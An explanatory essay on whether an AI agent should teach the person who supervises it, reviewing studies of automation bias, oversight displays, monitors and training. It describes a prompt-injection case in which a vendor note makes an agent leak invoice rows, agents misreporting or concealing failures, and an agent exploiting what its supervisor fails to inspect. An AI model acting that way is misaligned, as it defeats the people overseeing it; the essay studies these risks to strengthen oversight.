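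Instead of teaching the user, the software could learn her wishes from her past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found people's decisions about sharing data consistent enough to make prediction look feasible, though there is little data on any one person. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should consult them. Such systems could greatly reduce the number of questions users are asked, but their quality depends on the decisions they learn from. A system trained on the decisions of Yan's participants, for example, might have wrongly predicted that they were happy to have their private messages read.

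Some of what the manager knows is just data that the agent lacks. If the agent could read the delivery notes, it could see that the timber came only once. Her wishes are different, because she may not have formed them yet. She has to decide whether to pay a struggling supplier early, and the agent can't settle that from past invoices. She needs to see that there is a decision to make, and the agent could show her by asking a good question, without giving her lessons.

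### Will agents outgrow their supervisors?

If all this improves quickly, the manager will have spent two hours learning to catch errors that next year's agent won't make, or that she could never have spotted. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They place this under the heading "far future", which they note in a footnote may mean late 2026. There are signs of progress. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's study of expertise suggests watching whether expertise comes to matter less for success, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgement users now bring.

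As of late 2026, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But even a lesson that soon goes out of date can be worthwhile if it breaks even first. With the invented figures used earlier for the joinery firm, the lessons break even in under four weeks if nothing else catches duplicates, but take nearly nine months if an automated check stops nine in ten. A product's default settings can change within a year, so lessons that take nine months may be out of date before they break even.

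However, supervision may remain just as valuable as agents improve, because people give better agents more to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that failures have become less likely while the damage they could do keeps growing. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If an agent makes half as many mistakes but each does twice as much damage, the expected damage stays the same.

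The argument that lessons will become obsolete is strongest for lessons in checking individual actions, where automated reviewers already do better than most people, and weaker for lessons in judging plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than corrections, but people do seem to engage more with plans than with commands. A manager who learns to read Friday's list of payments and ask why the timber merchant appears twice has a habit that should remain useful through several versions of the agent.

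## Whether the agent is a fit teacher for its own supervisor

Critics who want someone other than the agent to teach users point to a conflict of interest. In the joinery firm, the agent that pays the invoices would also decide what the office manager learns about bad payments. If it teaches her to look for duplicate bills, she may never learn to compare the bank details on an invoice with those on file, but after catching three duplicates she will feel like a careful supervisor. A sensible firm wouldn't let its bookkeeper train the auditor, even if the bookkeeper were honest, because the auditor would pick up the bookkeeper's blind spots.

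### A conflict of interest without a motive

An agent's lessons could mislead the manager even if it has no motive to deceive her. It can only warn her about weaknesses it knows it has. If it doesn't realise that it treats every new invoice number as a new bill, it won't mention this, and the errors it can describe are probably the ones it already tends to avoid. Training can also bias the lessons, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks and pleasing users, and a user who learns to doubt the agent will stop it more often. A misaligned agent might also hide things on purpose. Researchers have found that agents sometimes misreport their own work, for example by concealing failures.

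Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who approves an action should gain nothing from the approval. If they are right, whoever trains that person should gain nothing from it either.

Teaching creates a further risk, because the agent would keep a record of which details the manager opens and which she skips. The agent could use this record to pick her next lesson, but also to find what she doesn't check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its supervisor won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem from her.

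### How approvals could spoil the lessons

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that arises without bad intent, because developers train and judge agents partly by users' reactions. An alert user reads a plan closely and sometimes withholds approval, while a tired user approves it if it reads smoothly. If the developer counts both users' approvals as successes, training favours whatever gets tired people to approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans. Users then check even less, and their approvals become worse evidence for the next round of training.

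In the joinery office, the agent could tell the manager that twelve invoices are matched and ready to pay. Or it could tell her that two of the twelve come from the timber merchant and that it can find only one delivery note. She would approve the short message in two seconds. The longer one would require a phone call, and she might then refuse. A developer who scores the agent by approvals would reward the short message, although the longer one is far more useful to the manager.

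Lessons could drift in the same way. A lesson that leaves the manager feeling capable will probably get a better rating than one that shows her she has just approved a forged invoice. After enough training on such ratings, the agent might teach her to trust it, even though everyone involved believed it was teaching her judgement.

This loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research on chatbots that found users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and gave good ratings to conversations that had pulled their beliefs or actions away from reality. They cite no case in which training on approvals made an agent's summaries harder to check. The loop also depends on the source of the reward. Developers increasingly replace human ratings with ratings by other models, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as a loss because it weakens human feedback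 as a correction. But the change also gives a tired user less influence on training, unless the rating model has learned the same preference for smooth summaries.

They suggest that before training on approvals, developers audit them against an independent measure of how well people were supervising. Developers could also check whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

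### Do explanations help people find errors?

An agent would teach largely by explaining what it does, so its fitness as a teacher depends largely on whether explanations make people better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web and runs code while showing the user its plan, its actions and screenshots.

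The first study used this standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Only three of the participants noticed. In a food order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket when it held only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

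Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so these figures aren't a reliable ranking of the formats.

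Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Explaining how an agent works is a good way to make its process look reasonable, so an agent that teaches its users could make its own mistakes easier to accept. The manager could learn that the agent matches each invoice to an order, find this sensible, and approve an invoice matched to the wrong order.

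For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot or line of the log, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g |
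|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time to judge, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7), when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. So with the new display, people who caught an error did so faster, and those who missed one felt surer of themselves, but accuracy was not meaningfully higher.

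The new display led to two more correct judgements out of 48, but it did not help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which participants sometimes rejected with the standard display but never with the new one.

The study had 12 participants, so all of these results are uncertain. The range of plausible effects on speed includes zero, and the range for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays.

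The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A manager who used such a display for ten weeks might become quicker and more confident, and feel that she was learning, yet still miss as many errors as before.

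### A record the agent does not write

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a display that never relies on the agent's account of what it did. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies individual invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is on the approved list and the file has a dull name. The user can see that sending the file breaks her rule only if she knows how the agent made it.

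The proposed solution is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which uses software separate from the agent to record each action the agent takes and trace which files came from which. Before the agent sends anything, the screen shows the user's original rule verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect, in this case that the auditor would receive an attachment containing material built from raw invoice rows. The user has to compare this with her rule herself, because the screen doesn't label it a violation. She can open the recorded events behind the statement and see where the record has gaps.

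The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in all. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests that a reviewer approves. Both matter, because a reviewer could get an unsafe approval rate of zero by refusing everything.

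| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

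Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. But 22.5 of those points came from giving people the facts, which a plain log also does. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The way the ledger arranges the facts may help, but 20 people per display is too few to be sure. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they used the log or the ledger.

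The experiment probably overstates how well the ledger would work in a real office. Reviewers stay suspicious when every other request is harmful, but the joinery manager might see one harmful request in several hundred. Decisions also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the plain prompt. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people learned anything, with or without the ledger, that would help them the following month.

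The ledger also moves the user's trust from the agent to the monitoring software. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful steps, missed seven and marked six as lacking enough evidence to judge. It caught 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier events, but only 51 when part of the activity record was missing. Hossain and colleagues call the summary a new point of trust and want a further study in which reviewers see deliberately wrong summaries.

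The results also support people who would rather not rely on users. When the monitor could block suspicious actions without a reviewer, the share of hostile runs that ended in harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The number of harmless tasks completed fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120.

### Asserting a conclusion and making it cheap to check

A designer can assert a conclusion, as with a green tick beside "invoice matched", or make it easy for the user to check. If the screen shows the invoice, the order and the delivery note side by side, taken directly from the mailbox, the manager can check the match herself. Whether she does depends largely on how long it takes. At ten minutes each, twelve invoices take two hours and she will skip most of them, whereas at ten seconds each they take two minutes.

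More information doesn't necessarily make an agent's work easier to check. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to audit the answer. A complete log provides transparency, but hardly any office manager will read one.

Lessons also differ in whether the manager can test them. The agent might tell her that it is reliable with known suppliers, which she can only believe or doubt. Or it might tell her to sort the bank statement by supplier and look for equal amounts. She can try this on the bank's own website, where the agent can't edit what she sees, and she will soon find out whether it works. An agent with a conflict of interest can do much less damage with lessons she can test, because she doesn't have to take its word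 for them.

But even if every lesson is true and easy to check, the course could still leave out forged bank details. The manager can't notice a missing topic that she has never heard of. So the choice of topics is the part of the teaching that most needs to come from someone other than the agent.

### What the biologists knew

Passi and Singh's fieldwork, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, shows where such topics might come from. They observed biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output.

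The team checked the agent's method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo's check was to plot the left and right legs together. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and relies on what Ryo knows about flies, so an agent doesn't need to have taught him anything.

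Some errors would get past this check. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks right, so a supervisor has to know something about the tools to look for the error, and biologists don't learn that from observing flies.

The team found such problems by giving agents repeatable tasks and examining the outputs, logs and failures. People who write lessons for supervisors could likewise run an agent on many invoices and turn its mistakes into exercises, without having to ask the agent about its weaknesses. Passi and Singh say that an agent's explanation of why it acted is a poor substitute for reliable records and may even do harm, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

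The scientists in the fieldwork also argued over how much of the method to put in their instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent too much room to misread the task, but full ones required so much detail that there was little point in delegating. A teacher who had seen the agent fail many times could save a newcomer much of that effort by explaining which few details to spell out. However, the study covers only expert users whose job is to evaluate agents. It illustrates how errors slip through, but it doesn't measure how often they do or test any lessons.

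### Who else could teach?

An employer knows what a mistake would cost and can give staff paid time to learn. Passi and Singh also want employers to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo its work. But the employer has usually bought the agent to save time, and may not welcome lessons that slow the Friday payment run. In a firm with eight staff, the manager who needs the lessons about the agent is probably also the person best able to give them.

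The developer knows more about the agent's failures than any employer could, because it sees them in thousands of offices and can tell which ones remain in the latest version. Yet it has much the same conflict of interest as the agent, since it trains the agent and profits when people use the agent more. It also has some reason to be frank, because a customer who loses £20,000 to a forged invoice may cancel the subscription and tell others why. Its lessons might therefore cover errors that embarrass the company more thoroughly than errors that nobody notices.

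An independent body, such as a bookkeepers' association, a consumer organisation or a regulator, has less to gain from the manager's approvals. It could compare products and publish their weaknesses. But it can't see a company's internal failure reports unless the company shares them, and its lessons may lag behind the product. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if they get access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment. A hospital chain could insist on these terms, but a joinery firm would have to accept the standard contract.

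A second AI model could teach instead, so the agent would not be explaining its own work. But a second model from the same company might share the agent's blind spots, and someone would still have to decide what it taught.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the teaching of supervisors between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to enable the supervisors of such a system to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

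The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets out who should do the teaching. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so an agent that taught its supervisor could be one way to comply.

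None of this binds anyone yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

It also weakened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. They used to have to ensure that their staff were AI literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply and, together with the member states, support smaller companies'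 efforts.

If the joinery firm were in the EU, it would therefore have to address the manager's understanding of AI, but a short course that never mentioned duplicate invoices would probably satisfy the law. The firm's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the stricter rules would not help her even in 2028. A person who uses an agent at home has even less protection, because the Act's definition of a deployer, which the German technical association VDE quotes, excludes personal, non-professional use.

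Lawyers also doubt that the oversight duties will work as intended. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty to make people aware of it. A provider could presumably claim to have enabled awareness by putting a warning about over-reliance in the manual. The World Economic Forum article adds that a regulation can guarantee a person the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when she should. It proposes that the rules require supervisors to show that they can override the system. For the joinery manager, that would mean catching a bad payment in a test.

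### Lessons that others write and the agent delivers

A compromise would be to have the agent teach lessons that other people write and audit. Medicine leaflets work in a similar way. The manufacturer prints the list of side effects, but a regulator approves the wording, so the company can't leave out the alarming ones.

An outside body might write a syllabus for every user of an agent that pays invoices, covering perhaps ten failures with an exercise for each. One would be a forged change of bank details. In a manager's second week with the agent, it would put a fake email from a supplier she knows in her practice queue. If she accepted the new details, the agent would show her how to check them by phoning the number in the firm's own address book instead of the one in the email. The agent would choose the supplier and the timing and tell her where to find the address book, but it would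 have no say in whether she learned about forged bank details.

Separate software would hold the answers and mark the exercises, so the agent could not make the test easier or report better results than she had earned. That software could also keep the record of what she tends to miss, and show the agent only which exercise comes next. Without that record, the agent would teach a little less well, but it would also know less about where she doesn't look. Auditors would compare a sample of the delivered lessons with the syllabus. They could also check the agent's summaries against the raw logs, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for supervision in general.

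Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it has obvious drawbacks. Someone must pay the writers and keep the syllabus up to date, and auditors who read the lessons would also see the firm's invoices. The writers would depend on developers to tell them about new kinds of failure. Under the amended AI Act, when one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original company must generally tell it about the system's known limitations and failure modes. Lawmakers could give developers a similar duty to inform the people who write lessons for users.

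The agent could still teach badly. It might deliver the exercise on bank details at half past four on a Friday, or rush through it in a tone that made forgery sound unlikely. Auditors would catch only some of this. They would catch an omitted lesson much more easily, because they could compare the lessons taught with the syllabus.

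## Whether supervision can be taught and how long the lesson lasts

An audited syllabus is worth paying for only if it makes the office manager better at supervising. Long before AI agents existed, researchers used simulated control rooms and ordinary office software to try to teach people to supervise machines. Some warned people that the machine could fail. Others let them experience a failure, told them where the machine was weak, or made them decide before they saw its answer.

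### Being told and being shown

A warning is the easiest lesson to give. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warnings with first-hand experience of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They asked 24 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

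The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On a second day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

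In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. Three faults later the aid missed another, and the two groups did about equally well: 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the trained group overlooked it. Bahner and colleagues attribute the warning-only group's improvement to the first miss, which gave those students the experience they had lacked.

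One failure on the job therefore taught the students about as much as two in training. This supports the view that users can be trusted to learn from experience, if the failure becomes apparent. A life-support fault becomes apparent because it eventually pushes the oxygen or the pressure out of range, but a duplicate payment may go unnoticed.

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, regardless of their training. Students whose training had included missed alarms looked around more while the aid was quiet (19 clicks a minute against 14), but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, by contrast, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but kept no closer watch when there was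 no alarm.

The joinery manager faces both kinds of error. The agent may pay a duplicate without flagging it, or mark a forged invoice "matched". On this evidence, practice with unflagged duplicates would do little to make her question the word "matched". Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function, which supports a syllabus with a separate exercise for each kind of error. They also see an advantage in such narrow learning, because people can distrust one function and keep using the rest. If one duplicate made the manager distrust everything the agent did, she would soon have to process all the invoices herself.

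### Can training prevent automation bias?

Two years later, Dietrich Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that experts suffer from both. If training were useless, an agent would have little reason to teach supervision. But in the spacecraft experiment, which Manzey co-authored, training had cut missed faults from 80% to 18%.

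The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means "stopped entirely". Training reduced the students' errors, but nearly a fifth of those who had met failures in training still overlooked the next one. Even instructions alone can help with some errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions from a machine. Neither that training nor working in pairs helped them notice problems that the machine had failed to report.

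Seeing an aid fail can also protect people against its wrong advice later. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation with 88 students who had all passed a test of finding faults by hand. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half of them. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

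The remaining mistakes are hard to prevent by teaching. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when questioned, four of them could not correctly say what they had seen, and three of those four insisted that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Similarly, the manager might open the delivery note and not take in that the timber came only once.

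Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to divided attention, since it appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. A lesson can teach the manager what to check, but it doesn't remove those other tasks. She may learn to check for duplicates on a quiet Tuesday morning and then approve Friday's payments without checking for them because she is on the phone with a customer.

### Lessons on where the AI is weak

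A staged failure shows a user that the machine can go wrong, but may not show them where to look for other errors. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to find marks it should not have awarded. The researchers recorded what participants wanted from their tools, but not whether it would have helped them catch more errors.

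Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, turned knowledge of this kind into lessons and tested them. Their software compared people's answers with an AI model's to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the model too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night. In each lesson, the learner judged one example and found out whether she and the AI had been right. She then read the general rule and could browse similar cases. At the end, she repeated any lessons she had got wrong.

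The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people alone or the AI alone. With lessons, accuracy rose to 82.6% and people decided faster. A simpler course, which took its examples from another method and left out the general rules, raised accuracy to 80.4%, but that gain could have been due to chance.

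Reminders during the test seem to have undone some of the lessons' benefit. When the screen also showed the relevant rule and recommended whether to rely on the AI, people who had taken the lessons were right 79.9% of the time. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer in two-thirds of cases, compared with a quarter without recommendations. They may have followed the recommendations instead of using what they had learned. Bainbridge had a similar fear about operators who take a computer's advice.

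The lessons did not help with the second task, answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. A likely reason is that people working alone got only 53% of these questions right, compared with the AI's 73%. Learning that the AI is weak at a subject is little help to someone who is even weaker at it. With the traffic lights, people were about as good as the AI, so they could rely on their own judgement instead.

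On that account, the joinery manager should learn well, because she can tell a good invoice from a bad one without help. She would probably still need someone to tell her where the agent is weak. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants had to infer an AI model's weaknesses from examples. Only half got them right, and that half then performed significantly better than the rest.

### Keeping beginners out of trouble

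Another way to teach beginners is to limit what they can do. Carroll and Carrithers (1984), in *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, took a commercial word processor and disabled functions that new users rarely need but that often lead them into errors and confusion. In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with this version, whether they learned by doing or followed written instructions.

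An agent could begin the same way, paying only known suppliers and handling no foreign currency. The manager would then spend her first week learning the payment queue and the stop button instead of exchange rates. But the word processor's training wheels protected learners from their own mistakes, whereas a supervisor has to catch the agent's. If the restricted agent handles only invoices it can't get wrong, she will learn where the controls are but won't practice deciding when to use them.

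There is also evidence that beginners need some room to make mistakes. Another text-editing experiment compared three ways of teaching complex procedures. The learners who did best on the final test could depart from the correct procedure, but were told when they had done so and could start again. Learners who could not depart from it did worse, as did learners who had complete freedom and no such guidance.

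Carroll's (1987) Minimal Manual, a short guide to a computer system, specifically trained people to recognise errors and recover from them. In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with it than with a comparable commercial manual. An equivalent exercise for the joinery manager would let a wrong payment through in the practice queue, then have her find it and ask the supplier for the money back. This older research is about learning to operate software that simply follows commands, so it can guide the design of such an exercise but can't show that the exercise would make her a better supervisor.

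### Deciding before the AI does

One kind of friction Mitchell and colleagues propose is having the user decide before she sees the agent's recommendation. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Zana Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of them in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations, reports that holding back information or asking the user for a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions.

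*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective interruptions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This is a serious problem for a product that people can reconfigure or cancel, as the impatient Codex users showed.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Showing people only part of the AI's solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers than giving no explanation did, but showing the whole solution worked better.

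Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on tasks closer to an agent's work. In their experiment, 214 people used AI for writing tasks, and the AI produced a plan along with each draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

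The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question didn't help further and may have done harm. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds by customer ratings would pick the less effective one.

For Friday's payment plan, a question about assumptions might be whether every invoice number stands for a separate delivery, which would lead the manager straight to the two timber bills. A "what if" question might be how the plan would change if the agent matched invoices to delivery notes instead of orders. That question is arguably more interesting, but it is less directly about the bills in front of her.

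Such questions can help when they are asked without teaching the user anything. The experiments mainly show what people do while the interruption is in place, whereas a teaching agent would eventually stop asking the question and rely on the manager to ask it herself. Ghosh and colleagues mention research in which explanations that withheld part of the AI's reasoning, or contrasted its choice with a plausible alternative, supported longer-term learning "in some cases". But a user who answers the question about assumptions every Friday for ten weeks might stop thinking about assumptions once the agent stops asking.

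### Finding out that you were wrong

In the lessons that worked for Bahner and Mozannar, learners found out whether they had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues isolated the effect of this feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

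When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which assistant to trust, going along with the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, repeated use taught them nothing about which to trust. The unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

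People also started out trusting and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. A new user may therefore trust her agent more at first than she would a new colleague, and if its errors stay hidden, she has no reason to trust it less. This is a strong argument for practice cases with known answers, where she can see the agent's mistakes.

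An assistant that is always wrong is unusually easy to detect, though. The first experiment also included one that was right half the time, and even with feedback, participants did not treat it significantly differently from the one that was always wrong. The joinery agent might be wrong about one invoice in a hundred. The manager has to recognise that invoice, because if she trusted the agent less on every invoice, she would refuse many good ones for every bad one she stopped.

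In these experiments, people with a high need for cognition resisted wrong advice best. In the psychiatric study, the forcing questions failed particularly with people who had a low need for cognition. Lessons that depend on enjoying hard thinking may therefore help less with users who seldom check the AI's work.

### Silent defects from a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study, comes closest to testing whether people can learn to supervise an agent. In it, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that the tests caught, and one with a defect that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

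One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To catch the defect this way, a participant had to think of such a test, run it and understand the result.

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second, they resolved nearly twice as many silent defects.

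| How far participants got with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise and resolve the defect. In the first round, four of the 15 people who produced evidence of the defect failed to recognise it, compared with one of 20 in the second. The improvements in recognising and resolving defects were statistically clear, but those in the two preceding stages could be chance.

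We can't tell how much of this was due to the feedback, because everyone received it. Participants had also practiced with the agent on three tasks, and some had become suspicious of the experiment. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in a laboratory where a third of the programs contain a hidden defect, but it might wear off within days in an office.

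Feedback did not make people better at judging their own performance. Their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Across both rounds, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve the defect. A manager who has stopped checking properly may therefore feel as confident as before, so her confidence is a poor guide to whether she needs another lesson. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

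Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. This fits the result on exam questions in Mozannar's experiment, where learning about the AI didn't help people who knew too little about the subject.

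### From one afternoon to week ten

Estimates of how long a lesson lasts range from a single task to about two hours. In the coding study, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a program with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. If that is typical, a user's alertness after a failure mostly fades once the agent succeeds again. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

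Reichenbach and colleagues found a more durable effect. They varied how many correct diagnoses the students received before the final wrong one. Five took about half an hour, and 20 took about two hours.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

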